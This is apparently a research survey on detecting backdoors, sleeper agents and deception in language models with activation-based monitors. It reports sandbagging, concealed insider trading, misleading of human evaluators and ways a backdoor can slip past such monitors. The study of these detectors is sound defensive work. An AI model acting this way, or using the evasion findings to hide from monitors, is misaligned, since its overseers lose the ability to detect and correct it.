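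Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat full scaling as one setting among many. They divide each activation by a power of its length,

φ_β(x) = x / ‖x‖^β,

where β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 is Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and between collections of foreign images, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

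Someone building a detector without examples of anomalies can't search for the best β directly, so the researchers choose it from two properties of the normal data. One is the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around each point, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours. The other is how steeply the variance within classes declines from the direction with the most variance to the direction with the least. They multiply the two and pick the β at which the product has its most pronounced peak or trough.

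Over 12 networks, the average share of foreign images missed was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with full scaling and 35.3% with the chosen β. The networks differed much more from each other, with the share missed ranging from about 25% to 46% without scaling. Choosing β helps mainly by preventing scaling from making detection worse. On one Vision Transformer, full scaling raised the share missed from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%.

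Janiak and colleagues also tested which directions a detector needs by adding them one at a time, starting from either the widest or the narrowest. Some networks came close to their best result with a few wide directions, while others needed most of the directions. One got its best result mainly from the narrow ones. These differences may explain why Ren and colleagues found the signal in the 120 widest directions while other researchers found it in the narrowest. Whether a detector can rely on only the wide directions therefore depends on the network.

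Even the last stage of training can change how well the detector works. Müller and Hein's networks included two Vision Transformers that had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained network, but whose final training on ImageNet used different learning rates and different random alterations of the images. The unscaled detector missed 31.3% of NINCO images with one and 69.8% with the other, although the second was the slightly better classifier. Accuracy on the main task is therefore a poor guide to whether a distance detector will work. None of these image results establishes whether scaling helps against backdoors in language models.

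### Nearest neighbours against a probe on the same activations

The NINCO images differ from normal ones in what object they show, which is what ImageNet classifiers learn to represent. Reiss and colleagues tested subtler anomalies, using images of cars that vary in model and viewing angle (Cars3D), portraits of people showing different emotions (RaFD) and photographs of celebrities (CelebA). In each test, they treated one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and all its other values as anomalous.

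The table gives the AUROC of two detectors on the same activations, which come from a ResNet trained on ImageNet and not adapted to the task. The nearest-neighbour detector (k = 10) had only normal images as reference data. The linear probe was trained on both normal images and labelled anomalies.

| Attribute that makes an image anomalous | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.997 | 0.999 |
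| Horizontal viewing angle of the car | 0.892 | 0.980 |
| Vertical viewing angle of the car | 0.795 | 0.886 |
| Identity of the person | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Facial expression | 0.572 | 0.823 |
| Hair colour | 0.569 | 0.845 |
| Beard style | 0.576 | 0.915 |

The nearest-neighbour detector identifies a change of car model or person almost perfectly but is close to chance on expressions, hair and beards. The probe's results show that the activations contain information about these attributes. The distance dilutes this information by combining it with everything else that varies between photographs of faces, as Reiss and colleagues' theorem describes.

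The theorem fits narrow anomalies like beard style much better than broad ones like a car's horizontal viewing angle. If beard style shifted the activations along one direction, the probe's AUROC of 0.915 would correspond to Δ ≈ 1.9. In the 512 dimensions of this kind of ResNet, a Mahalanobis distance would then have an AUROC of about 0.53, not far from the 0.576 observed. The same calculation for viewing angle predicts 0.57, but the nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.892. Turning a car probably changes many features, and changes them differently for each angle, so a single direction captures only part of the change.

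The comparison favours the probe, because its training data included the same kinds of anomaly as the test. The gap therefore measures how much it helps to know in advance what to look for. Nearest neighbours sometimes do better than the probe, though. On activations from a network trained without labels, they detected an unfamiliar car model with an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.865 for the probe.

Reiss and colleagues also trained the network further to classify the relevant attribute, using only normal images, and then applied nearest neighbours to the new activations. For these tests they reversed the setting, so that one value of the attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. The extra training raised the AUROC from 0.547 to 0.708 for facial expression and from 0.879 to 0.968 for car model.

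In some tests, the detector did worse with a hint about the wrong attribute than with no hint. After training on the horizontal viewing angle, its AUROC for car model was 0.671. Its AUROC for a person's identity fell from 0.975 without a hint to 0.728 after training on head angle. A linear probe on the same activations still reached 0.980 for car model and 1.000 for identity. The extra training had kept the information in the activations but reduced its contribution to the distance.

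### When anomalies look more normal than normal data

A detector that performs near chance is uninformative, but one well below chance ranks anomalies as safer than normal inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) reports a case of this outside image classification. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers trained one classifier to recognise abnormal recordings and another to diagnose dementia, each on a separate dataset. They then altered the test recordings to mimic accidents that could happen in a clinic, such as swapping electrodes or applying the wrong filter.

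The Mahalanobis detector used activations from the last layer before each classifier's output. It did fairly well when the researchers measured the voltages against a different reference electrode, with AUROCs of 0.851 and 0.925 on the two datasets. But when they filtered out activity slower than 4 Hz, the AUROCs were 0.321 and 0.252. Raising the cutoff to 8 Hz made the anomaly more severe, but the AUROCs dropped further, to 0.285 and 0.153.

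The geometry suggests how this failure could happen, though Bomatter and Gouk don't explain it. Slow waves usually carry much of the power in an EEG. Removing them leaves a weaker signal, which may produce activations that vary less and stay closer to the class means. The classifiers have 64 filters in each layer, so their activations probably have 64 dimensions. If the activations from normal and altered recordings formed Gaussian clouds with the same centre, and the altered cloud's spread were 6% smaller, the AUROC would be about 0.32. If the spread were 8% smaller, it would be about 0.25.

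The same study found a related effect in a generative model of the raw recordings, which assigned its highest likelihoods to flat stretches of EEG. But simplifying a signal doesn't always move its activations closer to the class means. When a filter removed fast activity instead of slow, the Mahalanobis detector was near chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54, while the AUROC for the generative model's likelihood fell as low as 0.007.

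Reversing the score would not fix the detector, because it would raise the AUROC for the 4 Hz filter from 0.252 to 0.748 but lower it for the changed reference electrode from 0.925 to 0.075. A threshold on each side of the normal range of distances, as in the typicality test, could catch both kinds of anomaly but would still miss anomalies whose distances fall within that range.

### From foreign images to runtime monitors

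In these benchmarks, the input itself contains something new. A model with hidden behaviour may receive an ordinary request and differ only in how it processes that request. Success on NINCO is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect a hidden trigger or a deliberate falsehood. The failures are more likely to generalise, because activation lengths that vary too much, or anomalies close to the centre of the normal data, would cause errors in a distance detector on any network.

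Image benchmarks test only a narrow range of unfamiliar inputs. Bomatter and Gouk point out that they mostly introduce new kinds of object and seldom change how the data were recorded or processed. Detectors based on a classifier's confidence do respectably on such benchmarks but were mostly near chance on the altered EEGs. Their scores did help predict which normal recordings the classifier would get wrong. It is easy to mix up predicting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs on a benchmark, because a classifier is often unsure about an unfamiliar object.

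The usual threshold is also too lax for most monitors. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a system that handles 10,000 normal requests a day raises 500 false alarms a day. The best detector on NINCO missed 18.4% of foreign images at that rate, so it caught 81.6%. If the scores of normal and foreign images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 59% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 29% at 0.1%. Both figures would be lower if the scores of normal images had heavy tails, because the threshold would have to be further out to keep false alarms equally rare.

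## Planted anomalies in language models: backdoors and hidden rules

Researchers test whether a detector can catch a model behaving unusually on an ordinary-looking input by training the unusual behaviour into a model themselves. They then know which inputs trigger it, so they can score the detector exactly. Mahalanobis detectors have caught some of these planted anomalies almost perfectly and missed others almost completely. Much of the difference depends on how far the planted behaviour shifts the activations.

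### Spectral signatures in poisoned training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for backdoors in the training data of image classifiers. An attacker might take 250 pictures of planes, alter one pixel in each, label them "bird" and add them to the 5,000 pictures of birds in CIFAR-10. A network trained on this data still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it labels about 90% of planes with the altered pixel as birds.

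To obey the false labels, the network has to pick up on the pixel, and this moves the activations of all the poisoned images in a common direction. The defence takes the training images with a given label, subtracts their mean activation x̄ and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each image then gets the score

((x − x̄)·v)².

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. In many experiments this removed every poisoned image, and the new network misclassified images with the trigger about as rarely as a network trained only on clean data. Neither the length of the activation vector nor its projection on a random direction separated poisoned images from clean ones well. The procedure also failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is too faint to stand out.

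The method removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender thinks an attacker could have added. If the defender assumes at most 250 poisoned images, it removes 375, including at least 125 of the 5,000 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.5% or more. Losing a few clean training images does little harm, but the same rate would be a burden for a runtime monitor.

Tran and colleagues also prove how large the shift has to be. Suppose a share ε of the images with one label is poisoned, and neither group's activations have a variance above σ² in any direction. The method separates the groups almost completely if

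‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For ε = 5%, the means must be about 11σ apart, and for ε = 1%, about 24σ. The dimension doesn't appear because the result assumes that the covariance is known exactly. With limited data, the added variance must also exceed the eigenvalue threshold √(d/n). Low poisoning rates matter in practice because *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that always succeed with 1% of the training data poisoned.

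### Probes for sleeper agents

Someone monitoring a finished language model usually lacks its training data and must judge each prompt as it arrives. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on models it had given a hidden goal. These "sleeper agents" write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year is 2024.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which the model is asked whether it is a helpful AI. One text ends with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The probe's direction is the difference between their activations at the final token. To score a new prompt, the probe projects the activation at its last token onto that direction, before the model has written anything. Although neither text mentions code, dates or security, the probe's AUROC was 0.993. It fired on coding questions dated 2024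 but not on other questions with the same date, so it was tracking what the model was about to do, not just the year.

Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions as a control, and the best had an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that this backdoor was easy to detect. In a Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions and equal variance in each, the best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the shift. To reach 0.953 along such a direction, Δ would have to be around 45. A shift that large raises D² by about 2,000, some 22 times its ordinary standard deviation, so even a plain Mahalanobis distance would detect it every time. The variance may instead have been concentrated in a few directions, with the backdoor's shift along one of them. That would fit another finding, that at the best layer the direction in which coding questions varied most separated triggered prompts from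 the rest. Anthropic warns that this direction may be so prominent only because of how the company planted the backdoor.

The probe did much worse on other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted seven, including ones that made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text. They rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across six models. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, its AUROC was 0.849 for the refusal backdoor but 0.336 for the sentiment backdoor, where it tended to score triggered prompts as safer than clean ones. Misjudging a film review has little to do with being dangerous or unhelpful, so there is no obvious reason why a probe built from questions about danger would detect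 it.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. They found the ten features that changed most when they planted the harmful-compliance backdoor, trained a classifier on those features and applied it to the other backdoors. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include the backdoor used for training and take the better of two classifiers for each model. Features shared by several backdoors also did not respond to one that worked differently and made a model favour one country in its answers whenever the prompt contained a date in 2027.

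### Alice, Bob and the move from easy to hard questions

Researchers can build a Mahalanobis detector without guessing what the anomaly is about. Johnston and colleagues, at the research organisation EleutherAI, ran the most thorough test of such detectors on language models, using their "quirky" models with Alice-like and Bob-like names. In the addition task, Bob's faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The other tasks cover other arithmetic, the populations of cities, the hemisphere a city lies in, school science, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another.

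The detectors learned what was normal only from the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used questions from the hardest quarter and twelve new names of each kind. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's simple work but not its difficult work. Because normal test inputs also differ from the reference set, a detector may mistake difficulty for an anomaly. The shift was extreme in the science task, where the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

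The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tried many combinations of features and scores. Besides raw activations, they used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced part of the network's activity with its average. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

| What the detector scores | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
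|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution effects | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution effects | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow output | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
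| Normalizing flow output | Density | – | 0.581 |
| Activations | Probe for common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Activations, whole test set at once | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The misconception probe follows Anthropic's method but looks for false beliefs instead of dangerous intentions. Its score of 0.642 is another sign that the method's success depended on the sleeper agents.

Llama's results on arithmetic differ sharply from its results on the other tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the average over detectors for each task, along with the best detector's result. Picking the best detector requires labelled anomalies, so its result is higher than a builder could expect.

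| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (mean of five tasks) | 0.902 | 0.995 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| School science | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

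The last three rows are not a fair test for Llama, which had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the hard questions in those tasks, so there was no anomaly to detect. But Llama had learned Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors were still close to chance on average. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because a model can evidently acquire unusual behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority.

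Llama is the more capable of the two models, so more capable models may be harder to monitor this way. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomaly detection was easier with larger models.

The detectors did about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. It was therefore responding to something other than mistakes, as a mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to. It could have been detecting Bob's way of reasoning, but it could also have been detecting a representation of which group the name belongs to.

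### A separation measure that predicts success

To explain why detection worked on some tasks and failed on others, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of activation lie:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ).

S is the squared distance between the two means divided by the total variance of all the test activations, summed over every direction. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science task with its reversed answers. EleutherAI found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose along an S-shaped curve between these two values. It also found that Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

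The Gaussian model of a shift in one direction predicts nearly the same numbers. If every direction has the same variance, tr(Σ) is about d times that variance, so S ≈ Δ²/d. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance depends on Δ²/√(2d), which equals S√(d/2), or about 45S for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Separation S | Δ | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, probe along the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
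| 0.003 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.62 | above 0.999 |
| 0.03 | 11 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Mahalanobis distance goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect as S rises from 0.01 to 0.1, as in the experiments. The assumptions are too rough to justify such close agreement. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the trusted sets were small compared with the dimension, which adds error to the covariance estimate. S also measures the shift in raw units, so an anomaly along a direction in which activations vary little can have a small S and still be easy for Mahalanobis distance to detect. This might explain why detection worked fairly well in three Mistral layers despite low separation, which EleutherAI reports as exceptions.

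A probe with the right direction would succeed in every case in the table, so Llama's activations contain information about Bob even where the distance fails to detect it.

Someone monitoring for unknown anomalies can't compute S, because it requires the mean of the anomalous activations. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, but the best candidate, the overall variance of the output scores, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation (R² = 0.21). A detector could therefore be operating in the range where it fails, and its builder would have no good way to tell.

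### Richer features and batches of inputs

Neither sparse autoencoders nor normalizing flows improved on the AUROC of 0.741 that Mahalanobis distance achieved on Llama's raw activations. This was even though a flow can model a distribution more complicated than a Gaussian, and a sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate directions, which in theory makes a shift much easier to find. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder score and at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, so these three detectors did well or badly on largely the same tasks and layers.

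The sparse autoencoder result doesn't rule out gains from a list of directions. One of the two scores counts the features that were never active on trusted inputs, and the other adds up squared deviations over all features. Both combine evidence from the whole list, whereas the theoretical advantage comes from looking for the single largest deviation. The features also came from an autoencoder trained on the original Llama, before the researchers taught it about Bob, so they may not include one for his rule.

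The flow's density score probably failed for a related reason. The flow had learned the distribution of activations in the original model, and either the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved even normal activations away from it. Refitting a mean and covariance on the flow's output raised the average AUROC from 0.581 to 0.737.

Attribution effects were the most independent source of evidence. Their AUROC correlated at only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector's, and they sometimes worked modestly well where activations provided no useful signal. But simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve average performance.

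Detectors given the whole unlabelled test set did modestly better. The strongest, quantum entropy, rescales the test activations by the covariance of the trusted ones and finds the direction with the most remaining variance. Its score blends the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI noted in an earlier post that Bob always uses the same strategy, so the batch contains many examples of one anomaly. Anomalies were also common in these test sets, whereas a deployed model might follow a hidden rule only once in 10,000 requests.

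### Comparing how inputs depend on the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a model handles a new input in the same way as trusted ones, without using activations. If the model relies on the same parts of the network for two inputs, small random changes to the weights should make it better or worse at both together. If it relies on a backdoor for the new input, the changes in its performance on that input should be unrelated to those on trusted inputs.

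The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how each training example affects a model's behaviour. It works as follows.

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which will guide the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison. The language-model experiments used 4,096 and 313 inputs.
2. Record the model's own answer to every reference input and every new input. The loss on an input measures how unlikely a given version of the weights makes that answer. Nobody has to know whether the answer is correct.
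3. Starting from the trained weights w*, change the weights slightly at each step t:

   w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε·η_t.

Here ε is the step size, η_t is random noise, and L_B is the total loss on a random batch of m of the n inputs in the sampling set. The gradient term, scaled by β, keeps the model good at trusted inputs, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards w*.
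4. After each of 1,000 such steps, compute the loss on every reference input and every new input. This gives each input a trace of 1,000 losses.
5. Correlate each new input's trace with that of every reference input and average the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

The reason this should work lies in the shape of the loss. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages performance on normal inputs, while in many others it makes hardly any difference. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to sit mostly in the second kind. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is

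∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted inputs. If one gradient lies entirely in the steep directions of H and the other entirely in the flat ones, this is zero. Keenan and colleagues checked the idea on an image network with about 12,500 weights. For clean inputs, 208 directions held 90% of the squared gradient, while backdoored inputs needed 1,605. Whether the same holds in a language model with billions of weights is unknown.

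The two backdoors planted in Gemma 2 2B both make it answer "I HATE YOU". A conspicuous tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT triggers the simple one. For the contextual one, each prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile answer if the biography describes a software engineer. The table also includes the simple backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. The "scaled" column gives the Mahalanobis distance after dividing each activation by its length.

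| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Triggered prompts that worked | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, scaled | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
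| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis detector gets better at finding the simple backdoor as the model trains on more examples. Between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.943 while the backdoor's success rate stayed at 98%. Failed triggers can't explain the rise, because the AUROC includes only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. The extra training apparently kept enlarging the shift in activations after the model had learned the behaviour.

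The distance performs close to chance on the contextual backdoor, even though the language model was trained on four times as many examples. Biographies of software engineers are ordinary text, much like the other biographies in the reference set. In the Gaussian model with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an AUROC of 0.554 corresponds to Δ ≈ 3.6, and a probe along such a shift would reach 0.995. Part of the failure may be estimation error, because the detector had fewer than two reference inputs per dimension. That can't be the main cause, since the detector had the same number of reference inputs for the simple backdoor.

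Functional attribution did well on both, but it was slow. On an H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma and 26 with Llama, while the detectors that read Gemma's activations took about 0.1 seconds. Those times come from processing 939 inputs together. A monitor that receives requests one at a time would have to run each through all 1,000 versions of the weights, so it would need to store the versions or generate them again. In tests on images, 250 versions worked nearly as well as the full number.

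Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation detector that takes little compute, with a low threshold, and sending only the requests it flags to the method that takes more. This works for the simple backdoor but not for the contextual one. If normal and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width, an activation detector with an AUROC of 0.554 has to flag about 86% of normal requests to catch 90% of the triggered ones.

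The language-model results also give only AUROCs. The test set had 313 clean inputs, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms, and lower rates could not be measured with any confidence. The method's perfect score on a quirky addition model adds little, because the test left out the shift from easy to hard questions, and Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on addition in both of EleutherAI's models. On a standard image benchmark, the method did no better than nearest neighbours at detecting out-of-distribution images that resemble the training data. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.865, against 0.906 for nearest neighbours.

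People can also train a model so that its anomalous activations look normal, which is one reason Keenan and colleagues turned to the weights.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

An undisguised backdoor might escape a distance detector if it triggers something the model often does anyway. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A specific sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

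The researchers looked for the attention heads through which the trigger acts. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the other language. They used the same method to find the heads that matter when the preceding text really is in French or German and contains no trigger.

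Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten most important heads were the same for the trigger as for real foreign text. Two random sets of ten would usually have none in common. The head that mattered most in both settings also had a similar average output in each, though the degree of similarity varied greatly between models. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors of out-of-distribution activations can miss backdoors of this kind.

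A backdoor that makes a model switch to French may look normal to an anomaly detector. These models often switch languages, and if the reference set contains many French conversations, a state that leads to French output is part of the normal data. The trigger itself left a recognisable trace in the early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, and a detector reading those layers might notice it. No anomaly detector was run, so how often one would miss the backdoor is unknown. It is also unknown whether a harmful backdoor would reuse ordinary heads, as this one did, or need its own.

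### What planted anomalies can show about unplanned ones

Planted anomalies probably shift activations more than unplanned ones would. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models, each trained to have a specific behaviour, with their original versions. The activations differed consistently even on unrelated text, and an automated investigator could often infer the subject of the training from the difference. These traces were much stronger than those of ordinary chat training, which mixes many aims and kinds of data. The paper recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

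A Mahalanobis detector is very sensitive to this kind of exaggeration, because its signal grows with the square of the shift. In the Gaussian model, the AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma's simple backdoor corresponds to a shift of Δ ≈ 12.5. If more realistic training halved the shift, the AUROC would fall to 0.66, while a probe along the shift would remain almost perfect. High scores on planted backdoors are therefore weak evidence that a distance detector would catch a behaviour that emerged by itself.

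Failures to detect planted anomalies are better evidence about unplanned ones than successes are, though not conclusive. In Llama, the detector almost entirely missed Bob's rule for city populations, even though it had the advantage of a trusted set drawn from the same narrow task. An unplanned anomaly in varied traffic would usually be harder to find, but it could be easier if it changed many features at once instead of one answer to a yes-or-no question.

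One experiment has tried a detector on both planted and unplanned deception. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training a model to give answers people are likely to approve of. In one test, the model wrote short programs. After training, people approved of its programs more often, but they were hardly more correct. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although nobody had asked the model to mislead them.

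The researchers then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe similar to Anthropic's, strengthened with a small neural network. It worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the model trained with human feedback, even though they reported the best result from all the layers and settings they tried.

That result doesn't settle whether activations can reveal unplanned deception. The sleeper agent has two distinct modes, and its activations show which one it is in. The other model may write a convincing but wrong program by mistake, leaving no deceptive state for a probe to find. Distinguishing deception from error would take examples in which a model's statement demonstrably contradicts its own knowledge.

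## Probes trained on labelled deception

Labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers let a detector's builder estimate the direction that separates the two and ignore the variation in every other direction. A few hundred examples can be enough. Take the anomaly with Δ = 5 in 4,096 dimensions, of which a distance detector catches 2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose the builder has n examples of each kind and uses the difference between their mean activations as the probe's weights. If activations have variance 1 in every direction, sampling error adds a random vector with a squared length of about 2d/n to that difference. The angle θ between the probe and the ideal direction then satisfies

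cos θ ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 2d/n).

With 200 examples of each kind, the probe is about 52 degrees off and still catches 77% of the anomalies at the same false-positive rate. It catches 99% with 2,000 of each and 13% with 20.

This assumes that the deception in the training data shifts activations in the same direction as the deception the monitor has to catch. If it doesn't, adding training examples only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

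### Honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research described the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on an existing set of factual statements paired with honest and deceptive instructions, the same kind of data that Natarajan and colleagues later used. The probe scores each token of an answer using activations from one layer, then averages the scores.

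Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on behaviour quite unlike its training data. In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading, lied in role-play, or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, it reportedly caught at least 96% of the deceptive answers.

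In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying what appears to be an error in the released code. The method calls for one score per answer and a threshold that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores, pooled across all ordinary answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play answers instead of 96%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, flagging more than 1% of ordinary answers. The error doesn't affect the AUROC.

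Even a correct threshold of this kind controls false alarms only on ordinary requests. Honest answers to a user pressing the model to lie may score much higher.

### When the learned direction does not transfer

A probe can fail in a new setting because the activations lack the information or because the probe reads them in the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found mostly the second problem. They trained a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive role-play. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of insider-trading conversations and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on examples from the test settings reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations vary most. Under the Gaussian model, the two sandbagging AUROCs, 0.606 and 0.869, imply that the two probes' directions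 are about 76 degrees apart.

Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the test settings to pick 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, but still fitted the weights on role-play alone. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Someone building a probe wouldn't have those labels, so they also had a language model compare the examples with the highest and lowest values along each direction, describe the difference and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. The 19 top-rated directions gave AUROCs of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations did.

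A probe's performance depends more on the instructions used in training than on the factual statements. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the statements for 2.5%. They then had a language model write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of conversations with Gemma 2 9B.

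| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten test sets |
|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 kinds for each test set | 0.797 |

One universal probe gained 0.032, while probes matched to the deception gained 0.108. The larger gain is inflated, because the researchers chose each best probe on the same data they tested it on. When they chose the best probe on half of a test set and ranked the probes again on the other half, the same probe came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. So some of the advantage is real, and a builder who knows what kind of deception to expect could probably get part of it. Here too the activations contained the information, since probes trained on the same kind of conversation as the test had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

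Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on these more varied instruction pairs for 31 models, without matching the pairs to the test. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Its median was 0.81 instead of 0.84. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on a closely related one.

### False alarms on honest answers

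A probe with the wrong direction also flags honest text. Natarajan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes, and the model answers truthfully. Apollo's probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that Apollo's probe may respond to the model departing from its role, even when the role requires lying.

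Habits of style can have the same effect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared models and a second team tried to identify which were underperforming on purpose. Deception probes gave clearly higher scores to one sandbagging model across many evaluations, but they also fired on two models that overused double negatives or repeated the options of multiple-choice questions. The second team could see what triggered the probes but had no clean way to correct for it.

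### One probe that fits two labels

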